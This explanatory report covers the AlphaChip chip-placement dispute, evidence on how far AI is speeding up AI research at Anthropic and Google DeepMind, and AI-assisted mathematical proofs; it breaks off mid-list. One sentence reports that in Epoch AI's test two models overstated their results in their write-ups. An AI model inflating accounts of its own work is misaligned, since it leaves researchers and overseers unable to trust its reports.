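One section of a chip can contain a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memories, and millions of tiny standard cells. Long wires between them waste power and delay signals, and crowded wires may be impossible to route. Standard cells are so small that software can treat them as points, but macros are harder to place. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) write in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* that there are more than 10^2,500 ways to arrange 1,000 items on a grid of 1,000 positions.

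AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a score. Each attempt has four steps:

1. The network chooses a grid cell for the largest macro. The program rules out cells that are already too full.
2. It places the other macros one at a time, in descending order of size.
3. A simpler program places clusters of standard cells, treating the wires as springs that pull connected parts together.
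4. The program scores the layout and adjusts the network to make choices that led to high scores more likely.

The score, or reward, is

R = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

A connection's estimated wirelength is half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle around its endpoints. For endpoints at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the rectangle is 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7. Congestion measures how crowded the wires are in the busiest tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

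The reward doesn't measure speed or power directly. Commercial software can take up to 72 hours to evaluate a layout, and the network needs tens of thousands of examples, so Mirhoseini and colleagues used wire length as a proxy, expecting shorter wires to improve speed and reduce power. The network also gets no reward until it has placed every macro. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) gives this as the reason the network learns so little from each attempt.

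In pre-training, the network trains on other blocks before it places a new one. In the largest version, it trained on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. It could then place an unfamiliar block in less than a second and improve the layout with further training on that block. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a pre-trained network reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one without pre-training.

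### What the *Nature* paper claimed

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that AlphaChip's layouts were "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics." They said AlphaChip took under six hours, while engineers needed months. A year earlier, *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a preprint about the same method, said the manual process "can take multiple weeks."

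The main evidence was a comparison on five TPU blocks that Google did not disclose. AlphaChip's layouts took up less area than the engineers' on four blocks, and used less power and shorter wires on three. Most differences were small, but on one block AlphaChip used 16% less area and 12% less power. Its worst timing violation was smaller on all five blocks, but its total timing violation was larger on three. RePlAce, an academic placement program, ran in under an hour, but its layouts for three blocks were unusable.

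Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, criticized the paper in *The False Dawn* (2023) and *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). He objected that the six hours left out pre-training. By the paper's figures, pre-training took 960 worker-hours (20 workers for 48 hours), and placing one block took up to 96 (16 workers for six hours). Spreading the pre-training over ten blocks would double the computing needed for each. This is a real omission, but pre-training and placing a block would still take days rather than months.

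Markov's objection to the human baseline is more serious. The paper does not report how experienced the engineers were, or how much time they spent waiting for changes elsewhere in the design. Without that information, nobody can say how much time AlphaChip saved.

### The dispute inside Google

A second group at Google challenged the result in an internal paper known as "Stronger Baselines." They compared AlphaChip with simulated annealing, which repeatedly moves or swaps components and sometimes accepts a worse layout so that it doesn't get stuck. The *Nature* paper had reported that AlphaChip beat this method, but the second group thought the comparison had used a weak version of it. They added two kinds of moves and a better starting layout. Markov reports that on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits, the improved version typically beat AlphaChip in less time, and that pre-training AlphaChip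 made little difference.

Google did not let the group publish its draft. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied to their critics in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), which quotes an internal committee's finding that the draft's conclusions were "not scientifically backed by the experiments." They say they gave the committee short scripts with which AlphaChip beat the improved annealing. They also say that Markov co-authored the internal paper and did not disclose this when he cited it as independent evidence.

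In 2022 Google fired a researcher who had disputed the work. He sued for wrongful termination, and the court filings include allegations of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny this and cite a Google investigator's sworn statement that the researcher admitted having no evidence for his suspicion. Outsiders can't settle the technical disagreement from these accounts, because both groups relied partly on TPU blocks that Google has not released.

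### The 2023 test and the replies

Google released AlphaChip's code in 2022 but supplied two important parts only as compiled programs. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, reconstructed those parts and tested the system on public processor designs. Simulated annealing, human designers and a commercial tool from Cadence all did better than the reconstructed system.

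Goldie and colleagues replied that the test had not used their method as published. Leaving out pre-training, they argued, was like judging the Go program AlphaGo on a version that had never seen a game. They also objected to the computing power, the length of training and the older chip technologies. (A smaller number of nanometers means a newer technology.)

The testers left out pre-training because Google had not released a pre-trained model and, according to Google's instructions, training from scratch gave results comparable to or better than the paper's. The same team ran a new study to address the objections and reported it in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a peer-reviewed journal accepted in December 2025.

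| Condition | *Nature* paper | 2023 test | 2025 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks | None | Google's released model, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Training | Up to 6 hours per block | 200 rounds | Up to 400 rounds, twice Google's suggestion |
| Chip technology | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

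The 2025 test still used fewer processors than Google did. Cheng and colleagues defend this by citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers, which recommended a setup with eight graphics processors and indicated that adding more data-collecting programs speeds up training but doesn't improve the results.

### What changed with pre-training

The broad result did not change. Cheng and colleagues tested three processor designs in each of three technologies, nine cases in all. Simulated annealing had the best reward in six cases and AlphaChip in the other three. Annealing also gave shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven cases, although AlphaChip had smaller total timing violations in more than half. On the two larger designs, layouts by human experts were better on the final chip measurements in five of six cases. The experts had spent less than 12 hours on each design.

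The clearest comparison used Google's public test case, a 7 nm version of Ariane with 133 macros. In this table, cost is the negative of the reward, with different weights, so lower is better.

| Method | Cost | Estimated wirelength (meters) | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 0.772 | 0.96 | 38 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.761 | 0.94 | 55 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 | 11 |
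| Cadence's commercial tool | 0.946 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Human expert | 1.126 | 0.93 | Not given |

AlphaChip's score was lower, and therefore better, than the 0.787 from Google's own published run, so the testers evidently did not run it badly. Annealing produced wires 14% shorter than AlphaChip's in a fifth of the time, without graphics processors. On a version four times as large, with 532 macros, annealing's wires were 12% shorter, and it took 10 hours compared with 189 for AlphaChip. Google has said that it uses AlphaChip on blocks with more than 500 macros.

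The table also suggests that the reward is a poor guide to the quality of the final layout. Cadence's tool scored much worse than AlphaChip on the reward but had the shortest wires. Cheng and colleagues compared how the reward and the final measurements ranked 30 layouts of another version of Ariane. On a scale where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated, the reward scored 0.40 against wirelength and 0.32 against power, but only 0.05 and 0.09 against the two measures of timing.

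Goldie and colleagues had answered a similar finding in 2023 by pointing out that AI developers often train on imperfect targets. Language models, for example, learn by predicting the next word. They also objected that the testers had looked only at layouts with low costs. The 2025 test did the same, with a slightly higher cutoff. The cost may therefore help reject bad layouts even if it can't rank good ones, but a lower cost is still weak evidence of a faster chip.

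Timing also varied greatly between runs. When AlphaChip was run from scratch nine times on one design, the standard deviation of total timing violations was 55% of the average. The *Nature* paper gives one result per block, so chance could explain many of its timing differences, including those that favored the engineers.

Some of the new findings supported Google. Pre-training made AlphaChip work on the 532-macro design, where training from scratch failed. In the 2023 test, AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when it was given a starting layout from commercial software, a step the *Nature* paper had not described. Goldie and colleagues replied that this step was unnecessary, and the 2025 test found no benefit from it.

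### Production use and *Nature*'s review

Google's best evidence is that it uses AlphaChip's layouts in its own chips. Goldie and colleagues list 10 in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p, 25 in Trillium, the sixth-generation TPU, and seven in Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls the TPU layouts "superhuman" and reports that they had shorter wires on average than layouts by Google's engineers. The chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

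Markov suggested that Google might be using an inferior tool on unimportant blocks because Google had developed it. Goldie and colleagues called this absurd, since TPUs are a multibillion-dollar project, and said it had taken them a long time to win the TPU team's trust. Their reply is partly persuasive, since engineers would be unlikely to adopt more layouts in each generation if the layouts were bad. But adoption does not show that AlphaChip beats a well-tuned annealing program, which Google may not have considered for those blocks.

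*Nature* attached a note to the paper in September 2023, warning readers that its performance claims were in question, and began a second review. Kahng retracted his original commentary in the journal, which had praised the work. Goldie and colleagues say an editor told them in April 2024 that "there is little that actually needs correcting." In September 2024, *Nature* removed the note and published an addendum by the authors, and Google released the pre-trained model. The decision vindicated the authors within the journal's process, but the TPU blocks behind the main results stayed secret.

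### Ricursive Intelligence

Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence in 2025 to automate much more of chip design. In January 2026, less than two months after its public launch, the company announced a $300 million investment that valued it at $4 billion, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the company's legal adviser. Nvidia's venture capital arm was among the investors. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that the company had fewer than ten employees and wanted to shorten chip design from years to weeks.

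*Ricursive Intelligence*, a post on the website of the company's lead investor, Lightspeed, describes the company's aim as "closing the loop between AI and the hardware that fuels it," and so speeding up the path to artificial superintelligence. AlphaChip is limited evidence for this plan because it automates only one step of chip design and was not the best tool for that step on public designs. The investment reflects what investors expect from the founders' next system, which may work quite differently from AlphaChip.

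### What would settle the dispute

Public tests have shown that the released version of AlphaChip can produce usable layouts but is not the best available method on the public designs tested so far. Other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, have reproduced the annealing results. The lack of pre-training can no longer explain why AlphaChip was outperformed in 2023.

Only Google has the data needed to tell whether AlphaChip is better on TPU blocks. Google pre-trains it on blocks from earlier TPUs, which may resemble the new ones more than a public processor does. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reports that the developers advise users to pre-train on their own blocks. Cheng and colleagues tried this with altered copies of their designs and got worse results than with Google's model, but they had no archive of earlier chips to use. The original results could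 also overstate AlphaChip's performance if the test blocks were close copies of the training blocks, as Markov suspects. The main 2025 results also leave out a newer method of placing standard cells that Google now recommends.

In May 2020, Google ran a blind study that was close to the right experiment. Engineers ranked unlabeled layouts of 20 TPU blocks by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial tool 13 to 4, with three ties, and another 15 to 1, with four ties. It also came first more often than the human designers. Goldie and colleagues say that license terms prevent them from publishing comparisons with commercial tools, though Cadence has since allowed Cheng and colleagues to share the scripts behind their own comparisons.

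A decisive test would repeat that study with the improved annealing program and current commercial tools, on TPU blocks that AlphaChip has never seen. It would run each method several times and report how much computing it used, including for pre-training. An outside group could do the work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the scores. Google could also publish results on standard public designs. Madden of Binghamton University told Communications of the ACM that such designs let companies compare methods without revealing their secrets. When the magazine later asked Google and DeepMind for benchmarks of AlphaChip, they did not provide any.

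## How much is AI speeding up AI research?

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research range from no significant effect to about twelvefold, largely because they measure different things. The highest figures come from counting code and asking staff, and the lowest from tracking how fast the models improve. METR estimates that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, which is between these extremes and prompted the shorter forecasts of November 2026. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup.

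*When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes two readings of AI's growing role in AI research. Some observers see the start of fully automated research and a rapid acceleration, while others see an ordinary extension of the software tools programmers have always used. Both readings are consistent with AI writing most of the code, so deciding between them requires measuring how fast research is moving.

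### Code written by AI

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic put into use, up from a few percent before February 2025. This share doesn't measure how much time engineers save. If they spent as long checking Claude's code as they once spent writing their own, the share could reach 100% with no gain in speed.

Google DeepMind's use of AI to write code has grown quickly without a clear effect on the overall pace of its research. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code. The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September. Yet a main finding of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, is that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration"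 of AI research and development.

The amount of code per engineer is slightly more informative. At Anthropic, it stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose eightfold. Anthropic does not reward staff for lines of code, so they have little reason to pad their output. The company still thinks the figure overstates productivity, because it does not measure quality.

When code takes less effort to write, people also use it for less valuable work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so Claude did not save the company that much time.

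Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to estimate the real speedup implied by an eightfold rise in code, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions. A reader commenting on his post illustrated the difficulty with an example in which researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work, and every project needs both in fixed proportion. Even if coding took no time at all, they could finish only twice as many projects and would produce twice as much code. If the proportions are fixed, code could rise eightfold only if coding used to take at least seven-eighths of their time. More likely, each project now uses more code than before.

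OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own figures in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company reported that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress probably would not keep pace with these increases because research has many possible bottlenecks.

### What staff say

In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That last condition usefully excludes work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

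An earlier Anthropic survey had more serious problems. In its February 2026 risk report, the company used a staff survey to help argue that its models were far from automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence either way because of its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no." METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons.

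Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that by November, Anthropic staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 times from the company's internal models. The rise from four to 12 may well reflect real improvement, since the models had improved too. But each person can judge only their own work, while the company's progress depends on how many experiments it finishes and how good they are. Four researchers who each design experiments four times as fast may still have to wait for the same chips.

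### Tests on set tasks

Anthropic tests how much each new model can speed up the same small training program, which avoids guesswork about productivity. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. The size of these speedups depends on how inefficient the starting program was, but the difference between models is still striking because the task and the starting code stayed the same.

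Anthropic tested its models' judgment at 129 moments chosen because the researcher had chosen poorly. Another copy of Claude, given the outcome of each session, judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. The best model's proposal was judged better in 51% of these cases in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In the 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the figure was about 20%.

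Together the two results give a rough idea of how the model compares with a researcher overall. If a share p of all decisions are detours and the rest are good choices, the model wins this share of the time:

0.64 × p + 0.20 × (1 − p)

Researchers still choose better than the model more often than not, unless they go astray in more than 68% of their decisions. Even so, a model that is right when the researcher is wrong could be useful as a second opinion.

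In Anthropic's most ambitious test, AI agents worked on how a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

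Outside tests have focused more on originality. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They already knew of the human method, so the task was partly a test of their memory.

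*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) had reported a similar weakness. Its agents did all the engineering for two research questions taken from unpublished work, but the original researchers rejected both results. The two studies cover only one training method and two questions, and newer models may do better. Still, they suggest that agents are much better at carrying out experiments than at finding a new idea or recognizing that a result is unsound.

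How much this weakness matters depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a great deal without having many original ideas, but faster execution will help less if progress depends more on a few good choices of direction.

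### Real work inside the companies

Tasks from a company's normal work are messier than benchmark tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents complete, without human help, 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. An average over such different tasks is a poor guide to how much faster the whole project will go, because the slow parts may be the ones that AI does badly.

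The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks have given a misleading picture of this work. He compared estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark with the length of task that agents complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied.

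Naam's comparison is good evidence that benchmark scores do not measure how long a job an AI agent can do unsupervised at a company. It is weaker evidence about how much AI speeds up work. A benchmark task comes with clear instructions and everything needed to finish it, while internal tasks often depend on knowledge that colleagues share informally. Engineers can supply that knowledge as the agent works, so an agent that needs help every hour can save a lot of time even though it would score poorly on a test of working alone.

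### Controlled trials

A randomized trial directly measures how much time AI saves. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025, with 16 experienced open-source software developers. They listed 246 real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Without random assignment, developers might reserve AI for the easy tasks, which would make it seem to save more time than it does.

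The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took about 20% longer when they could use AI. The true effect could plausibly have been anywhere from almost no slowdown to nearly 40%, but a 20% time saving was very unlikely. The models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, so the trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI. It remains the clearest evidence that skilled people can misjudge how much AI speeds up their own work.

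METR started a larger trial in August 2025, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). This time, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be compatible with no effect. METR also considered the results unreliable because AI had become so popular that some developers would not join a study that might forbid them to use it, and many who did join held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

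For example, suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would save 10% of the time on five of them and 70% on the other five. The average saving is 40%. If the developer keeps the second five out of the study, the trial will find a saving of 10%, even though METR assigned every task it received at random.

METR (2026) therefore concluded that its estimate was probably a lower bound. It also noted that cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50 may have changed who took part. By February 2026 the evidence suggested that newer tools sped developers up, but the trial could not show by how much. Neither trial studied AI researchers at a leading company, who have better models and much more computing power.

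### The overall rate of progress

The measures so far concern the work that goes into AI. A company can also measure whether its models are improving faster than they used to. To do this, it needs a single scale for comparing old and new models, even if they never took the same tests.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides such a scale, and Anthropic has its own version, AECI. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

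expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The parameter a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, a model one unit above it 73%, and a model two units above it 88%. Analysts choose the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores. They can then plot each model's C against its date, and the line gets steeper if progress speeds up.

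The scale becomes less reliable as models approach perfect scores. When a is 1, a rise from 50% to 51% corresponds to 0.04 units of capability, but a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 0.7 units. A few errors in the answer key can therefore have a large effect on the measured capability of the strongest models.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside attempt to measure acceleration at a leading company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.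 It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public evidence is an index called AECI. METR found that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because earlier data understated the performance of Anthropic's older models, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

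Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. Adding unreleased internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument harder to defend.

A faster rise in the index does not show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because companies began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Those models improved two to three times as fast as others. People could have produced that acceleration without AI's help. But the shift to reasoning models does not fully explain METR's result, because companies were already selling them during much of the earlier period that METR compared with the past year.

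METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and says that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the cause. If the overall rate is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure that the AI Futures Project used in its November forecasts. But METR calls the 80% a guess, and readers can't see most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic redacted it, saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

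METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose the redactions, which makes it a better source than the company alone. It also acknowledged that it could lose future access by criticizing redactions. The estimate therefore deserves considerable weight as an informed judgment, but less as a repeatable measurement.

Anthropic's own statements had been moving toward the same figure:

| Source | Speed of progress compared with the past |
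|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| Private version of the same report | Just under 2 times, possibly more |
| Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| METR, using Anthropic's models, November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| METR, using all developers' models, November 2026 | 1.4 times |

In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) objects to the difference between the first two rows. The public report said AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. The public wording was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

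The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The threshold is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

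News reports tended to omit that METR's estimate is about capabilities on well-specified tasks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), for example, summarized the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR considers the link between its estimate and wider abilities uncertain. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

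### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require making researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one cause of that progress.

The first concerns training. Models improve because companies use more computing power and because researchers find methods that use it better. Suppose that, out of 100 units of normal progress, better methods contribute 60 and growth in computing power contributes 40. If computing power grows as before, doubling total progress to 200 units requires methods to contribute 160, so they must improve about 2.7 times as fast. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

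Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In the simple economic model Cotra uses, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, discovering methods twice as fast takes four times as much effective labor, and three times as fast takes nine times as much. She raises her estimate of today's uplift to about ten, because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones.

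This is close to the 12 that staff report, but the agreement is weak confirmation because Cotra calls her figure very uncertain, and different assumptions would give a much higher or lower one. The calculation is more useful for showing why estimates in this field differ so much, since a large gain in individual output can mean a much smaller gain in the rate of progress. For example, the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's March poll would double the pace of new methods and raise overall progress to about 1.6 times normal (0.4 + 0.6 × 2), before allowing for discoveries getting harder.

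### Google DeepMind's report and its chief's remark

Google DeepMind also tracks its models on an internal capability index. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, by the news site Decrypt (October 2026), reported that the index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab credited to more computing power and organizational investment. A lasting speedup should make the trend steeper over several models, so one high score isn't enough to show it. The lab's explanation is plausible, since Alphabet plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, but outsiders can't check how much each cause contributed.

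The report's second finding is that AI is automating some parts of research but people remain involved. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide the AI repeatedly or contribute. This is good evidence against fully autonomous research, but it doesn't rule out a speedup, because a person guiding AI may finish much sooner than one working alone. METR found both human involvement and rapid acceleration at Anthropic.

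On November 29, The News International reported that Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. He was using the phrase in its broad sense, to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

His remark and the October report can both be true. If discoveries are getting harder, AI's help could be essential to keeping progress at its old rate. The index would then show a straight line, but would have flattened without AI. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining a faster launch schedule, and the lab released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. A company can release models more often without improving them faster. He spoke after the report's data ended, so the pace may have changed by then.

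The chief executive's statement conflicts with the report if he meant that AI had already made the lab's capabilities grow significantly faster during the period the report covers, but he gave no figure that would settle this. The report is the stronger evidence for that period because it includes measurements. A chief executive has reason to present his lab as fast-moving, while the lab has reason to avoid a finding of strong acceleration, which could oblige it to adopt stricter safeguards. FutureSearch notes that the lab says it has not reached its own thresholds for automating and accelerating research.

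The contrast with Anthropic may be real. The two companies use different models, tools and indexes, and one could be speeding up before the other. METR's lower figure for all developers is consistent with that. One company's index could also be misleading, but outsiders could check this only if both companies applied the same method to the same kinds of data.

### Measures that could reveal a real speedup

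*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposed 14 measures and listed what each can miss. The one closest to acceleration itself is compute efficiency, the yearly reduction in the computing needed to reach a given score. If a company needed 10,000 units of computing last year and 5,000 this year, its methods have become twice as efficient. This measure excludes gains from training bigger models, which make a capability index hard to interpret.

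A rise in efficiency could still come from hiring more researchers or giving them more computing power for experiments. Other measures on the list can help to separate these causes:

- The number of researchers, which can show whether a company is getting more done with a similar staff.
- How computing power is divided among tasks. A shift toward running AI models for internal use suggests that they are doing more of the research.
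- Spending on computing as a share of all research spending. This tends to rise with automation, but it also rises when chips get more expensive or training runs get bigger.
- How researchers spend their time, recorded by software instead of remembered for a survey. If AI takes over coding, people should spend more of the day on choosing and checking work.
- Which actions AI may take without human approval.

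Chan and colleagues also recommend trials that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together on the same research tasks. METR's experience suggests that it will be hard to find people willing to work without AI. If AI alone did as well as people and AI together on varied tasks, that would be strong evidence that people were no longer needed for those tasks.

The most convincing evidence that AI is speeding up AI research would be compute efficiency rising faster than before for several years, while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments grow no faster than before. One year of faster gains would be less convincing because it could reflect a single lucky discovery.

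Some of these data are beginning to appear. A November follow-up to OpenAI's September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), covers the use of agents relative to labor costs, researchers' time, experiments and OpenAI's own version of the capability index. Udinmwen reports that some top OpenAI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. A company would not normally pay that much for a tool it considered useless, but spending is an input to research and doesn't measure its output.

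The most informative figures are also the ones competitors would most like to see, so Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which could then publish industry totals. These totals would show whether AI research as a whole is speeding up without revealing any company's methods, but a sharp acceleration at a single company might not show up in them.

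## Do AI's results in mathematics and science show that a singularity has begun?

Mathematics provides the best evidence for a singularity in the sense Jack Clark used in October 2026, when he said that AI was making science move so fast that people could hardly keep up. Between October 6 and November 24, AI models settled several of the field's most famous problems, and mathematicians now have many correct proofs that nobody fully understands. The evidence from experimental sciences is much weaker.

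### The papers of October 2026

On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers written by a model it had not yet made public. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the papers form 372 groups of results, and OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. Even if every failure took as much time as a success, that would be only about 32 hours per result.

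The release included three results on very well-known problems:

- A proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even a slightly better approximation than a standard method gives is too hard to compute efficiently.
- A proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the famous conjecture about prime numbers.
- A faster way to multiply large n × n matrices, in about n^2.25 steps. The previous record was about n^2.37.

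People had posed the problems and developed the mathematics that the model used. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the quasi-Riemann proof relied partly on techniques of Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. Dunn called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas." OpenAI supplied many, but not all, of the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument.

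### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis that limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula, li(x), estimates how many primes there are up to x. If the hypothesis holds, then for every x above 2,657 the estimate is off by less than

√x × ln(x) / 8π

For x = 1 trillion, this allows an error of about 1.1 million. The actual error is 38,263 out of 37.6 billion primes. Counting can confirm such cases one at a time, but a proof is needed to cover every x.

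The size of the error depends on the zeros of Riemann's zeta function, the points where it equals zero. The hypothesis puts all the important ones on a single line. A zero at distance d from that line would allow errors of roughly x^(1/2 + d). Aaronson (2026) noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already proved that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. For x = 10^24, that allows errors of about 10^21, while the full hypothesis reduces them to about 10^12.

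Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the full proof on November 20. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of the work. He says he had the idea of combining two methods he had seen work in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. By his account, Claude then supplied many of the decisive steps and "far outpaced" him near the end. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* observed that this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding the AI.

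The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks is probably more than people have ever written in the language. Nobody could check that by reading. According to Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers established four things within a day:

1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where specialists had examined it.
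2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
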